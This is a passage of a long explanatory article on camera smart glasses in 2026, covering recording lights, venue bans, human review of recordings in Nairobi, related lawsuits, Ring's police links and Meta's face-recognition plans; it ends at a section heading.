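If the device records 5 percent of the time, a lit light is unexpected and gives a bystander 4.32 bits of information, while a dark light is expected and gives 0.07 bits. The average, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.07, or about 0.29 bits.

| Share of time the device records | Lit light (bits) | Dark light (bits) | Average (bits) |
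|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 4.32 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| 50 percent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 95 percent | 0.07 | 4.32 | 0.29 |
| 100 percent | 0 | Never happens | 0 |

The average information a recording light gives, measured in bits, rises until the device records half the time and then falls. But a lit light, which is what warns people, gives less information the more often the device records. At 95 percent, only a dark light is surprising, so bystanders would have to look for the moments when they are not on camera. At 100 percent, the light never changes, so they cannot learn from it when the device is recording. Bystanders seldom know how often a device records, and bits measure surprise, not how much someone minds being filmed. Still, the calculation shows why making a light brighter or tamper-proof cannot make it informative if it never changes.

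Wearable cameras may well come to record more of the day. In May 2026 Meta offered some users early access to auto-capture (listed in its *AI glasses release notes*), which it promotes as a way to capture the moment hands-free. The always-on "super sensing" prototypes would go much further.

If the light turns on only for saved photos and videos, it remains a useful sign of those, but a dark light no longer means the camera is off. Suppose that in one hour a wearer films for 3 minutes with the light on, and the assistant uses the camera for another 12 minutes with the light off. The camera is then running for 12 of the 57 minutes when the light is dark, or 21 percent. With the prototypes, the light could stay dark all day while the glasses took thousands of pictures.

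A light that never goes out would still be useful, because it marks the device as a recorder. If one pair of glasses in every hundred recorded continuously and carried a constant light, the light would identify that pair to a bystander, giving her 6.6 bits of information. She would not need to know when it was recording, because it always would be. She could sit elsewhere or keep her voice down. The odd shape of Google Glass marked its wearers in the same way, until manufacturers turned to frames that look ordinary. The light would lose its value if nearly everyone wore such glasses, because people would have to assume that any pair was recording, as Korean drivers can assume that the car in front has a dashcam running.

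## The 2026 backlash against camera glasses: covert filming, sales and venue bans

In 2013 Google picked 8,000 people to buy Glass. Meta and EssilorLuxottica, the Franco-Italian owner of Ray-Ban and Oakley, introduced their camera glasses in 2023 and had sold 2 million pairs by February 2025 (UploadVR, *Meta smart glasses drive EssilorLuxottica's growth*). EssilorLuxottica sold more than 7 million pairs of AI glasses in 2025 alone (EssilorLuxottica, *Q4/FY 2025 Results*, 2026). The market analyst Omdia estimates that Meta shipped another 3.4 million in the first half of 2026, bringing the total to roughly 12 million (EconoTimes, *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds*, 2026). Complaints grew as the glasses spread, and in 2026 courts and other venues began to ban them.

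### Why these glasses sold

Glass embarrassed many of the people who wore it, while Ray-Ban Metas come in ordinary Ray-Ban shapes such as the Wayfarer. Glass cost $1,500, while the cheapest Meta Glasses, released in June 2026, start at $299. The Ray-Ban models designed mainly for people with prescriptions start at $499, according to EssilorLuxottica's *Q2/H1 2026 Results* (2026). Someone who needs new glasses anyway can buy these at an optician's and compare the price with that of an ordinary pair.

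The new glasses also let people do things they already wanted to do, such as take photos and videos hands-free, play music, make calls and have conversations translated. Oakley's sports model works with the fitness services Strava and Garmin. Several of these uses need only a speaker and a microphone, so someone can wear the glasses all day without filming anything.

These changes solved the wearer's problems but made things harder for everyone else, because strangers cannot recognize the glasses by their shape and the low price means there are more of them. The CNIL warned that the moderate cost could spread sensors throughout social life.

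### Covert filming

Most of the anger has been about men who film women without telling them and post the clips on social media. Allegations of such filming have led to criminal cases in several countries. At Molotov's, the San Francisco bar, people were angry because they suspected they were being filmed. A posted clip confirms the filming, but the woman in it may find out only when someone sends her the link.

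A small minority of wearers can do a lot of damage. If one owner in 10,000 filmed women in this way, that would be about 1,200 people, each of whom could film several strangers in an afternoon. Their clips are public, while few people post videos of ordinary uses such as listening to music. People therefore mostly see the worst uses, and wearers who behave well get blamed too, as happened with the insult "Glasshole". In *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them*, Bell (2026) reported in July that online criticism was affecting how people wore the glasses and whether they wore them at all.

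### What the French told their regulator

The best survey of public opinion comes from France, where from 22 to 29 January 2026 the CNIL questioned 2,128 adults online, chosen to represent the adult population. Of these, 67 percent said that smart glasses pose a risk to privacy. Respondents also reported distrust, unease, worry and annoyance. They were concerned about consent to being filmed, what happens to the data, and misuse of the pictures with AI, for example to make deepfakes.

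Seeing a risk is a weaker opinion than wanting a ban. The customers Denning and colleagues interviewed in Seattle cafés were reacting to a particular person in the room, while the CNIL asked about smart glasses in general. The French survey also predates the American court bans and the summer's news about Meta's prototypes, so it cannot show whether opinion has hardened since.

In June, the CNIL published advice asking wearers to tell people nearby when they use the glasses, switch off functions they no longer need, and get consent before posting pictures of others. It also told them to turn the glasses off wherever they would have to turn off a phone, advice Google gave Glass owners in 2014. The CNIL also recommended that wearers avoid using the glasses in places where people do not expect them. Taken literally, that covers almost everywhere, since few people expect ordinary-looking glasses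 to contain a camera.

### Which places have banned them

The strictest rule is in New York's courts. The state's court system has barred recording eyewear from all 1,240 of its courts since 20 July 2026, and no other American state had gone that far, according to *Smart glasses privacy reckoning* (Constantin, 2026). The rule covers glasses and headwear that can record sound or video, including prescription frames with a camera. Anyone who arrives wearing them, including lawyers and court staff, must hand them to court officers. The rule's stated aim is to stop secret recording.

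By mid-November, Parvez (2026), in *Some places have already banned AI glasses*, could list schools and theatres beside courtrooms. Governments are considering bans too:

| Place | Status | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| New York State courts | In force since 20 July 2026 | Visitors, lawyers and staff hand over any eyewear that can record sound or video |
| Courts in England and Wales | In force | Visitors hand in Meta's glasses at the entrance |
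| Some schools and theatres | In force | Each place sets its own |
| Parks, beaches, schools, museums and health facilities in Norway | Announced on 5 October 2026; the government has yet to bring a bill | A temporary ban at selected places, while experts advise on longer-term rules |
| Federal workplaces and public service offices in Australia | Proposed | Restrictions on use |

Bans serve different purposes in these places. Courts want to protect witnesses and the hearing itself. A pub that bans the glasses, as the 5 Point in Seattle did with Google Glass, is protecting its customers' enjoyment of each other's company. Cinemas also want to stop people recording films, which was their main worry in 2014. In exam halls the main problem is cheating. The glasses can read the paper and speak the answers into a candidate's ear without saving a picture, so exams need a rule against the device,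 not just against recording.

### Why a court can act faster than a parliament

New York's ban began as an internal memo. Constantin reported it on 8 July, and it took effect 12 days later. Norway's government announced its plan on 5 October and promised a bill as soon as possible, without giving a date. That month the EDPB, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, adopted a preliminary statement recommending limits on use in sensitive places, among other measures. Kimery (2026), in *Australia, Europe and US move to restrict smart glasses over privacy concerns*, described regulators worldwide as moving from warnings to restrictions, but building operators had imposed most of the restrictions in force by then.

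Venues can restrict camera glasses more easily than parliaments can. A court, for example, can require visitors to leave them at the door without a majority vote or proof that anyone recorded anything. If the rule works badly, the court can change it within a week. A parliament has to write one law that covers courtrooms, beaches and blind people using the glasses in a supermarket, and set the punishment for breaking it.

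A venue ban works best where staff check people at the entrance, and many courts already search visitors. Norway's list includes parks and beaches, where nobody checks people on the way in, so a ban there would depend on other visitors noticing the glasses and complaining.

EssilorLuxottica objects to rules for one kind of device. Its spokesperson told Reuters that rules should protect people's rights, leave room for innovation and apply consistently across technologies, EconoTimes reported. This has some merit, since a phone can record a witness as well as glasses can. But the CNIL points out that someone has to take out a phone and aim it, while glasses film whatever the wearer looks at. A rule that treated both the same would either be too strict on phones or do little about glasses.

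### Where bans break down

To enforce a ban, staff have to spot the camera glasses. Suppose 500 people wearing glasses enter a courthouse in a day, and 5 of those pairs contain a camera. Officers would have to look closely at 100 pairs for every camera they find. Phone apps that detect the glasses' Bluetooth signal could shorten the search, though they sometimes give false alarms. Honest visitors will hand over their camera glasses when they read the sign, so people who get through with them are more likely to have meant to film. The ban still helps against them, because someone caught with a hidden camera in court can no longer claim he forgot he was wearing it.

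Prescription lenses make these bans more troublesome. Few people were affected when a cinema wanted a customer to take off Google Glass in 2014. All three shapes of the new Meta Glasses can take prescription lenses, and EssilorLuxottica designed two Ray-Ban frames for people who need them. A witness who gives up her only pair may be unable to read a document that a lawyer shows her. A lawyer who bought camera glasses as his everyday pair now needs a second pair for work. Court officers also have to look after fragile glasses that their owners cannot easily do without.

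Blind and deaf people may depend on the functions that the rules forbid. The CNIL acknowledges that smart glasses can help people who have trouble seeing or hearing. Glasses that describe a room to a blind visitor need a working camera, and glasses that caption speech for a deaf visitor need a working microphone. An exemption would help them, but guards would have to ask strangers about their disabilities, and other people in the room would not know why someone was allowed to wear a camera. A court could instead lend out equipment that it controls, such as a captioning screen, but a small pub probably could not.

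New York's rule depends on whether eyewear can record sound or video. EssilorLuxottica also sells Nuance Audio, glasses that work as a hearing aid for people with mild to moderate hearing loss. They have to pick up other people's voices to work, so court officers may need to know whether a given pair can store sound, which nobody can tell by looking.

Most of the work of enforcing these bans falls on people who did not choose them. A court officer has authority and colleagues nearby, but a barman has to decide whether a customer's glasses are the banned kind, ask someone who may have been drinking to take them off, and deal with the response.

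### Have sales slowed?

Growth has slowed sharply, though sales were still rising in the third quarter of 2026. Omdia's estimates come from Cyprus Mail's *Global AI glasses shipments surge in 2025 as Meta dominates market* (2026) and EconoTimes, and the revenue figures from EssilorLuxottica's own reports, except for the third-quarter total in euros, which EconoTimes gives:

| Period | What it measures | Amount | Change on a year earlier |
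|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | AI glasses shipped, all makers | 8.7 million | +322 percent |
| 2025 | AI glasses shipped by Meta | 7.4 million | +281 percent |
| First half of 2026 | AI glasses shipped, all makers | 4.2 million | +127 percent |
| Second quarter of 2026 | EssilorLuxottica's revenue from AI glasses | Not published | Almost doubled |
| Third quarter of 2026 | EssilorLuxottica's revenue from all wearables | €486 million | +20 percent |

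The last two rows measure slightly different things, because EssilorLuxottica's *Chiffre d'affaires T3* (2026) gives one growth rate for AI glasses and Nuance Audio together. But Reuters reported that sales of the glasses made with Meta had slowed from earlier in the year (KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*). In the first quarter, AI glasses were still a main contributor to growth in North America and Europe (EssilorLuxottica's *Q1 2026 Revenue*, 2026). Wearables contributed more than 4 percentage points of the group's 11.7 percent growth in the third quarter of 2025, but about 1.2 points of its 9 percent growth a year later, when their revenue rose by €84 million.

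Meta publishes less sales data. Revenue at Reality Labs, the division that makes its headsets and glasses, fell 6 percent to $443 million in the third quarter. Lower sales of Quest virtual reality headsets caused the fall, which growth in AI glasses partly offset, according to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026).

High shipments in late 2025 offer a simpler explanation than the backlash for at least part of the slowdown, although it came in the same months as New York's ban and the reports about Meta's always-on prototypes. If shipments rose 127 percent to 4.2 million in the first half of 2026, they were about 1.85 million in the first half of 2025, which leaves almost 7 million for the second half of that year. Doubling that in the second half of 2026 would have taken nearly 14 million pairs in six months. EssilorLuxottica had planned to be able to make 10 million a year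 by the end of 2026, so growth had to slow even without a backlash.

Other factors could have lowered the figure too. Buyers may have been waiting for Google's glasses, and the $299 models bring in less money per pair, so the number of pairs sold may have grown by more than 20 percent. These explanations don't rule out an effect from the backlash. EssilorLuxottica does not publish sales of the glasses by country, so nobody outside the company can check whether sales slowed more in places with bans. Sales figures also don't measure how many pairs go unworn, which is where the change Bell described would show up.

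### What makers have done

By October 2026 EssilorLuxottica's share price had fallen by nearly half from its record a year earlier. Analysts told Reuters that the slump began with investors' worries about how the company was run and about its smart glasses, particularly privacy and sales expectations. Analysts at Bernstein also named the opposite worry, that smart glasses might do so well that they disrupt the ordinary eyewear business. The shares rose 14 percent in a day when third-quarter results showed strong sales of ordinary glasses.

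The companies are still investing. In June 2026 EssilorLuxottica announced that it would convert a whole production area of its plant in Agordo, Italy, to wearables, with work to start by early 2027. Meta can survive a bad year, which Narrative, the lifelogging company, could not. Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.13 billion in the third quarter, while Meta as a whole took in $64.6 billion in revenue. Meta has also spent the year defending its recording light against tampering, which suggests that it plans to keep selling cameras.

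The one sign of a retreat came in September 2026, when reports appeared of Meta glasses without a camera. Such a pair could still play music, take calls and translate speech, but it would do much less for a blind user. It could not film bystanders, though they would have to take the wearer's word for that, because it would look like the pair with a camera. The microphone would also remain. Anna in the café would be no better off, and a court officer in New York would still have to take the glasses away if they could record sound.

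## What happens to recordings after capture: human review, AI training and police requests

A venue ban can prevent a recording, but once a device has made one, the recording may go to people its owner never thought about, and the bystanders in it have no say in where it goes. Secondary use means using a recording for a purpose other than the original one, such as training an AI model or helping the police. Several such uses have come to light since 2019, and each time many of the angriest people were customers who had bought the device.

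### One picture, from a kitchen to a training set

Where a picture from Meta's glasses goes depends on whether it is for the wearer or the AI assistant. To take a photo or video for personal use, the wearer presses a button on the frame and the recording light comes on, according to Carleton University. Politis' *Europe Sounds Alarm Over Smart Glasses* reports that Meta says these recordings stay on the device unless the wearer shares them. Pictures for the AI assistant go to Meta immediately.

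Suppose Martin is wearing Meta's glasses in his friend Lena's kitchen and asks the assistant what he could cook with the vegetables on the table. The glasses take a picture, which also shows Lena in her dressing gown and an open bank statement. The app on Martin's phone sends the picture to Meta's servers, where software generates an answer. A contractor may later look at the picture and label the objects in it so that Meta can use it to train a model to recognise vegetables better.

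| Step | Martin, the wearer | Lena, the bystander |
|---|---|---|
| The glasses take the picture | Asked for it | Nobody asked her, and no light came on |
| The app sends it to Meta | Accepted this in the terms of use | Has accepted no terms |
| Software answers the question | Wanted this | May have overheard the question |
| A contractor looks at the picture | Accepted it only if he agreed to terms that allow it, perhaps without reading them | Does not know that contractors do this |
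| Meta trains a model on it | The same | Does not know, and has no account through which to object |

Reports differ on how much choice Martin had. Fortune (2026) reported that the footage contractors saw came from users who had opted in to sharing data for AI training. The Decoder found that Meta needed the wearer's active consent to store voice recordings for product improvement. But it also found that the assistant automatically processed speech, images and sometimes video, that users could not turn this processing off, and that Meta could share the data with third parties. Both accounts may be right, since an assistant has to process a picture to answer a question about it. But a wearer who accepts that processing to get an answer has not clearly agreed to let a stranger look at the picture.

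Meta's glasses sometimes take pictures without the wearer's agreement. The assistant used to use the camera only after hearing the words "look and". UploadVR explained that an update removed this requirement, which made the assistant more natural to use but accidental pictures far more likely when the glasses wrongly detect "Hey Meta". In the United States and Canada, Live AI, which holds a continuous conversation with the wearer, can also send video clips.

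Lena may have a legal right to see the picture and have Meta erase it. But the G7 regulators note in the survey published by the CNIL that people who don't know a device has recorded them will not use such rights. Training also makes erasure harder, because deleting a photo from an app does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

### What workers in Nairobi saw

On 27 February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published an investigation into Sama, a Kenyan company that labelled data for Meta (TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta's AI glasses say they see users' most intimate*). Sama workers in Nairobi described watching footage from Ray-Ban Meta glasses showing people undressing, using the toilet and having sex, as well as bank details. One worker said of the people in the videos, "I don't think they know, because if they knew they wouldn't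 be recording".

Another worker described a man who left his glasses on a table, where they filmed his wife changing her clothes. If the account is accurate, a recording light would have done little to warn her, because nobody was wearing the glasses and she had no reason to look at them.

Meta replied that contractors sometimes review content that people share with its AI, and that it filters the data first to protect privacy. In *Meta faces UK, EU privacy scrutiny after report on AI glasses content*, Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2026) report that Meta told them subcontractors review only content that users choose to share. Meta therefore confirmed that people look at some of the recordings, but it disputes how the public should understand this. By its account, asking the assistant a question can count as sharing, which few people would guess. The wife of the man with the glasses had shared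 nothing, and some of the workers said they could see faces despite the filter.

Regulators questioned Meta, but the public has learned little from the answers. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) called the allegations "concerning" and wrote to Meta, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The Irish data protection authority also wrote to the company. When someone requested the ICO's correspondence with Meta about the glasses, the ICO withheld it (ICO's *IC-487988-F4L7* (2026)).

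In Kenya, a rights group asked the data protection commissioner to examine whether the people in the footage had consented to their images and conversations being used for AI training (TechCabal's *Kenyan rights group wants Meta's smart glasses footage investigated*). More than 150 organisations and individuals supported the request. The commissioner's office replied in a letter dated 31 March that it had already opened its own investigation and would announce the outcome, Nation reported.

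Meta ended its contract with Sama, and 1,108 workers got six days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses*. The people who had spoken out, or their colleagues, lost their jobs. The cancellation did not help the people in the footage, who had already been seen, or end human review. In September, a Meta spokesperson told Hong (2026), in *Feeding the beast*, that if people use Meta AI, "we may review that data" to improve the company's products.

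### Owners sued first, bystanders joined later

On 4 March 2026, five days after the investigation appeared, Gina Bartone and Mateo Canu filed a proposed class action against Meta and Luxottica of America, EssilorLuxottica's American subsidiary, in the federal court for the Northern District of California (Bartone v. Meta, case 3:26-cv-01897). The plaintiffs argue that Meta advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" while sending recordings to contractors. By 26 March, the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) had 19 named plaintiffs.

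In July, Judge Edward Chen chose three law firms to lead the case (Daily Journal's *Chen taps Cotchett team to lead Meta AI glasses privacy class action* (2026)). On 31 August they added a claim for people who had never bought or worn the glasses. They argue that even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to be recorded cannot have consented to what Meta does with the recording afterwards, because Meta never told bystanders about it. Meta rejects the allegations and says it will fight them, and no court has found them to be true. In early October, Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders* still described the bystander class as proposed, so the judge had yet to decide whether the case could proceed on behalf of all bystanders.

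The order in which people joined the suit has a simple legal explanation. A buyer can point to an advertisement, a price and a broken promise. Lena was promised nothing and has no contract to rely on, which puts her in roughly the same position as the people photographed by strangers whom Warren and Brandeis wrote about in 1890. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg asks whose privacy Meta meant when it promised a product "designed for privacy".

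Having no contract may sometimes help a bystander. In September a federal judge in California dismissed a separate suit that accused Meta of secretly capturing Facebook users' voiceprints, because the plaintiff had agreed to Meta's use of his data when he opened his account (Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*). Meta can't use that defence against someone who has no account. But many bystanders have a Facebook or Instagram account, and Meta might argue that they agreed when they opened it. It would be odd if joining Instagram also settled what a neighbour's glasses may do, but judges have yet to rule on it.

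The lawsuits are better evidence of what Meta told its customers than of how many are angry. Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class* counted dozens of consumers suing, out of millions of owners, and law firms look for plaintiffs. Ryan Clarkson, one of the lead lawyers, has been recruiting European buyers, according to GDPR Local's *Smart Glasses and GDPR*. In October another owner sued over recordings made without the phrase "Hey Meta" (Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*).

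### The smart speakers of 2019

Smart speaker owners had a similar experience seven years earlier. In April 2019 Bloomberg reported that Amazon employed thousands of people around the world to listen to and transcribe recordings from its voice assistant, Alexa. In July the Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained more than 1,000 recordings from a contractor who worked on Google's assistant. In 153 of them, nobody had spoken the trigger phrase. Later that month the Guardian reported that contractors checking recordings from Apple's assistant, Siri, regularly heard medical conversations, drug deals and couples having sex.

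| Company | What it changed | What it later paid |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Let users opt out of human review from August 2019 | $25 million in 2023, to settle a US government case about keeping children's voice recordings |
| Google | Paused the review, then asked users to opt in | $68 million, in a settlement of January 2026 |
| Apple | Paused the review, then limited it to users who opted in and to its own employees | $95 million, in a settlement of December 2024 |

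The suits against Apple and Google were mostly about accidental recordings and what the companies did with them, so the payments were not for human review alone. Both companies denied wrongdoing. The payments also came late and were small for firms of this size. Apple earned $95 million in profit about every nine hours in 2024.

Apple and Google made bigger changes within weeks of the news than Meta made in the following six months. They stopped the reviews and then asked users for permission, whereas Meta changed its contractor and continued them. One possible reason is that a company can still sell speakers that understand requests slightly less well, while Meta is trying to build an assistant that understands whatever the wearer sees, which requires pictures of ordinary life.

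Customers kept buying in both cases. The research firm Strategy Analytics estimated that companies sold 146.9 million smart speakers in 2019, 70 percent more than the year before. Sales of AI glasses also kept growing after the Swedish investigation, and their slowdown later in the year may have been unrelated to the revelations about Kenya. So far, owners' outrage has led to changes to settings and lawsuits far more reliably than to lower sales.

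Companies can also reverse these changes after people have bought the device. In March 2025 Amazon withdrew a setting that let owners of some Echo speakers process requests on the device instead of sending recordings to Amazon, because its new AI features needed the recordings.

Meta's most visible concession since February, the reported glasses without a camera, does not change the human review of recordings. The glasses would keep six microphones, according to Colliander (2026) in *"Pervoglasögon" utan kamera kan bli svar på kritiken* (the first word is Swedish for "perv glasses"), and the contractors who reviewed Siri recordings worked from sound alone.

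### Ring and the police

Ring, which Amazon bought in 2018, makes doorbells and home cameras that send video to the company's servers. In May 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused Ring of letting every employee, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, see any customer's videos. The FTC said one employee had watched thousands of recordings of at least 81 women in places such as their bedrooms and bathrooms. It also said Ring had used customers' videos to train its software without their consent, and that the company's weak security had let hackers into customers' accounts.

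Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete videos its staff had improperly reviewed, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from them. Deleting the models and algorithms matters most for AI training, because it removes what Ring had learned from the videos. The FTC later sent $5.6 million to 117,044 customers, about $48 each. Visitors and neighbours who appeared in the same videos received no payment, because the case was about what Ring owed its customers.

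The police also wanted the footage. By the summer of 2019 Ring had arrangements with about 400 American police departments, whose officers could use Ring's app to ask residents for video of a particular area and time. Owners could refuse, but the passers-by they filmed were not asked. In 2022 Amazon told Senator Edward Markey that it had also given the police footage without the owner's consent 11 times that year, in what it judged to be emergencies. Ring closed the request tool in January 2024 and brought back a similar one in 2025 with Axon, which sells body cameras and evidence software to the police. Ring then announced plans to connect the tool with Flock Safety, which runs a large network of cameras that read number plates.

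Ring advertised a feature called Search Party during the Super Bowl on 8 February 2026. Someone who has lost a dog posts a picture, and AI searches for the dog in recent video from nearby outdoor cameras with the feature switched on. It was on by default. If the AI finds a similar dog, the camera's owner gets an alert and decides whether to share the clip.

Many viewers worried that the system could search a neighbourhood for a person as easily as for a dog, and Ring's separate feature for recognising familiar faces added to that worry. Ring replied that Search Party was not designed to look for people. Some owners posted videos of themselves taking their cameras down. Four days after the advertisement, Ring and Flock cancelled their planned link. They said the link would have taken more time and resources than expected, and that no customer's video had reached Flock.

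The Super Bowl quarrel suggests that owners can get angry when their cameras are put to a use they didn't choose, even if nothing intimate is exposed. The Nairobi footage and the Siri recordings were intimate, so people might have been upset only because strangers saw or heard them. Search Party looked at dogs in the street. People seem to have been angry to discover that a camera they bought to watch one front door had become part of a search system, on a setting they had not chosen. Dashcam owners in Korea bought their cameras to produce evidence, so a request for evidence doesn't surprise them.

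### What the companies say in their defence

The companies have a real argument for human review, because a person listening to a clip can tell that the software misheard its trigger phrase, which the software cannot reliably detect itself. The accidental recordings, which are the most embarrassing, are therefore among the most useful for preventing more of them. The companies also say that reviewers hear only a small sample, which Google put at about 0.2 percent of audio clips in 2019. If people made 500 million requests a day, that would still be a million clips a day.

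They also say that users can opt out. That is a fair answer to Martin if the setting exists, he can find it and it stays where it is, but it doesn't help Lena. She has no account with the glasses, so she has no setting to change, and Martin's choice also decides what happens to her picture. The G7 regulators accept that getting consent from people in the background can be practically impossible. That might excuse a wearer for taking a picture, but it is harder to see why it should excuse a company for using the picture again, since the company doesn't have to train on that particular one. Whether European law allows this reuse is a separate question.

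Companies could get much of the benefit in other ways. They could pay volunteers to wear the glasses in places where everyone present has agreed, although this footage would contain fewer of the unusual situations in which assistants make mistakes. They could also hide the people in a picture before anyone sees it, as Google has promised to do with faces. If that works, Lena's face would be hidden from the assistant and from anyone who sees the picture later, but the bank statement on her table would still be visible.

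## Face recognition: when the camera can name a stranger

Google promises that its new glasses will hide the faces of people nearby before its assistant processes a picture. Meta, by contrast, has been developing software since early 2025 that tells the wearer whose face they are looking at. Someone who films a stranger in a café normally doesn't learn her name. If his glasses can identify her, he may find out where she works and what street she lives on while she is still there.

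### From a face to a name

Face recognition software first searches a picture for faces. It crops and straightens each one so that the eyes and mouth are always in roughly the same place. A neural network then converts the crop into a faceprint, a list of numbers that is similar for two pictures of the same person and different for pictures of different people. The software compares this faceprint with a stored set and reports a match if its similarity to one of them passes a threshold.

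A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two faceprints. If the software scales every faceprint so that its squared numbers add up to 1, the cosine is simply

*s* = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ,

where *a* is the new faceprint, *b* a stored one and *n* the length of the lists. Suppose faceprints had only three numbers, and the camera has just produced (0.6, 0.8, 0). Compared with a stored faceprint for Paul of (0.8, 0.6, 0), the score is 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96. Compared with one for Anna of (0, 0.6, 0.8), it is 0.48. With a threshold of 0.7, the software reports Paul. Real faceprints are much longer, and Meta's software used 2,048 numbers.

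The designer chooses the threshold. A high threshold makes the software miss people it should recognise because they have turned their heads or are standing in the shade, while a low one makes it give more people the wrong name.

The software also has to compute a faceprint for everyone it checks, including people who are not in the stored set, because it cannot determine whether someone is in the set without one.

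### How often it names the wrong person

A false match occurs when the software identifies two different people as the same person. Suppose this happens once per million comparisons. If the wearer passes 500 strangers a day and the glasses store 1,000 faces, the software makes 500,000 comparisons a day and, on average, one false match every two days. With a million stored faces, it makes 500 false matches a day.

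What matters to the wearer is how many of the names she gets are right. Suppose she also passes ten people she knows, and the software recognises nine of them:

| Stored faces | Comparisons with strangers | False matches a day | Correct matches a day | Share of reported names that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 9 | 99 percent |
| 1,000 | 500,000 | 0.5 | 9 | 95 percent |
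| 1,000,000 | 500 million | 500 | 9 | 2 percent |

The software is equally accurate in all three rows. With a million stored faces, it would give about 316 of the 500 strangers at least one wrong name, and some of them several.

The false match rate also differs between groups. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested algorithms from many developers and found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times more frequent for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. At ten times the rate, the wearer with 1,000 stored faces would get five wrong names a day instead of one every two days.

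Better software reduces these errors but makes the privacy problem worse, because strangers are less likely to be misidentified. If false matches fell to one in a billion comparisons, glasses with a million stored faces would make only one mistake every two days.

### Google's refusal and a demonstration at Harvard

Google announced on 31 May 2013 that it would not add face recognition to its products without strong privacy protections, and that it would not approve such apps for Glass for the time being. It set no date for reconsidering and had not changed the policy when Glass left the consumer market. A small company called FacialNetwork developed a Glass app, NameTag, to identify strangers, and in early 2014 Senator Al Franken asked it to delay the release. Meta later used the same name for its own project.

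For years, Facebook recognised faces in photographs to suggest whom users should tag, and it shut that system down in 2021. That year it also considered face recognition for the first Ray-Ban glasses, but dropped the idea because of technical difficulties and ethical concerns.

In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed that people could add face recognition to smart glasses without waiting for the manufacturer to do it. Their project, I-XRAY, combined Ray-Ban Metas with a commercial face search service and identified strangers on the Boston subway. They published a video as a warning and said they would not release the software, according to Android Authority.

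Meta replied by pointing to the recording light on the frame. A passenger could see from the light that a camera was running, but not that its owner was looking up her name. The students had also used only ordinary features of Meta's products and got the face recognition from another company. A manufacturer can refuse to build face recognition into its glasses, as Google did, but it has much less control over what people do with a picture once it leaves the glasses.

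### Meta's plans for NameTag

In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta wanted to bring back face recognition. The Oman Observer ran the same article as *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses* (2026). The feature, which could arrive within the year, would let wearers identify people and get information about them from Meta's assistant. The options Meta was considering included recognising people connected to the wearer on a Meta service and recognising strangers with a public account, for example on Instagram. Two people familiar with the plans said wearers would not be able to look up just anyone.

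An internal Meta document from May 2025 acknowledged "safety and privacy risks". It proposed offering the feature first to people attending a conference for the blind, but Meta did not do so that year. It also recommended launching during a "dynamic political environment", when the civil society groups likely to attack Meta would be busy with other matters. The publication of that recommendation probably did more than anything else to unite the groups.

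On the day the article appeared, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) asked the FTC and state enforcers to stop the plan. In March, Senators Edward Markey, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden wrote to Meta to ask how it would get consent from bystanders. They also asked whether wearers could build their own sets of faces by uploading pictures of people they knew and, if so, how Meta would check that each of those people had agreed. The senators accepted that face recognition might benefit blind users (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

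On 13 April, 75 organisations sent Meta an open letter, which the ACLU of Massachusetts (2026) published. They included trade unions, civil rights organisations and groups working for survivors of domestic violence. They feared that stalkers would identify women, that opponents of abortion would identify patients outside clinics, and that federal agents would identify protesters. They also expected activists to use the glasses against company executives. The organisations rejected opt-outs and gradual safeguards in advance, because they saw no way to get meaningful consent from everyone the glasses would scan.

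That argument is strongest against a system that recognises strangers and weaker against one that recognises a few friends who have signed up, although the second system still has to scan everyone else.

### What was in the app

On 4 June 2026 WIRED reported that parts of NameTag were already on millions of phones. Mehrotra and Cameron (2026), in *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses*, found the code in Meta AI, the app that accompanies the glasses. The code was inactive, and ordinary users could not switch it on. According to WIRED, the app was designed to turn faces into faceprints, compare them with a set on the phone, and show the alert "Person recognized". It would crop pictures of faces it did not recognise, index them and store them on the phone for later processing.

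The phone would have kept a stranger's face, and the software might have been able to attach a name to it later. Meta would not say how long the app would keep these pictures or whether it would ever send them to its servers.

The code worked well enough that a researcher who examined it for WIRED got it to recognise a photograph of the philosopher Michel Foucault. But this required special tools, and no report showed that Meta had used the system to identify anyone in public.

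WIRED's reports differ on when Meta added the code. Its first accounts said that much of the machinery had been in the app since January, while its July account said that NameTag code appeared in January and that the core components were present by May. The July account is more precise and fits Mehrotra and Cameron's finding that Meta had added the code over several updates. The first code therefore dates from January 2026, before the New York Times article, and the working system was in place by May, but it is less certain how much of it the January version contained.

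On 5 June, the day after the first report, Meta released an update without the face recognition software, the alert or the folder for unrecognised faces. A label in an internal menu and a dead link remained. Researchers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, had confirmed the original finding by examining the app's code without running it. Quintin and Alajaji (2026), in *Meta Strips Facial Recognition Code From Smart Glasses App After Public Outcry*, reported that the update appeared to have removed the models and databases too. The EFF claimed victory but warned that deleting the code did not mean Meta had changed its mind.

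### Meta's account

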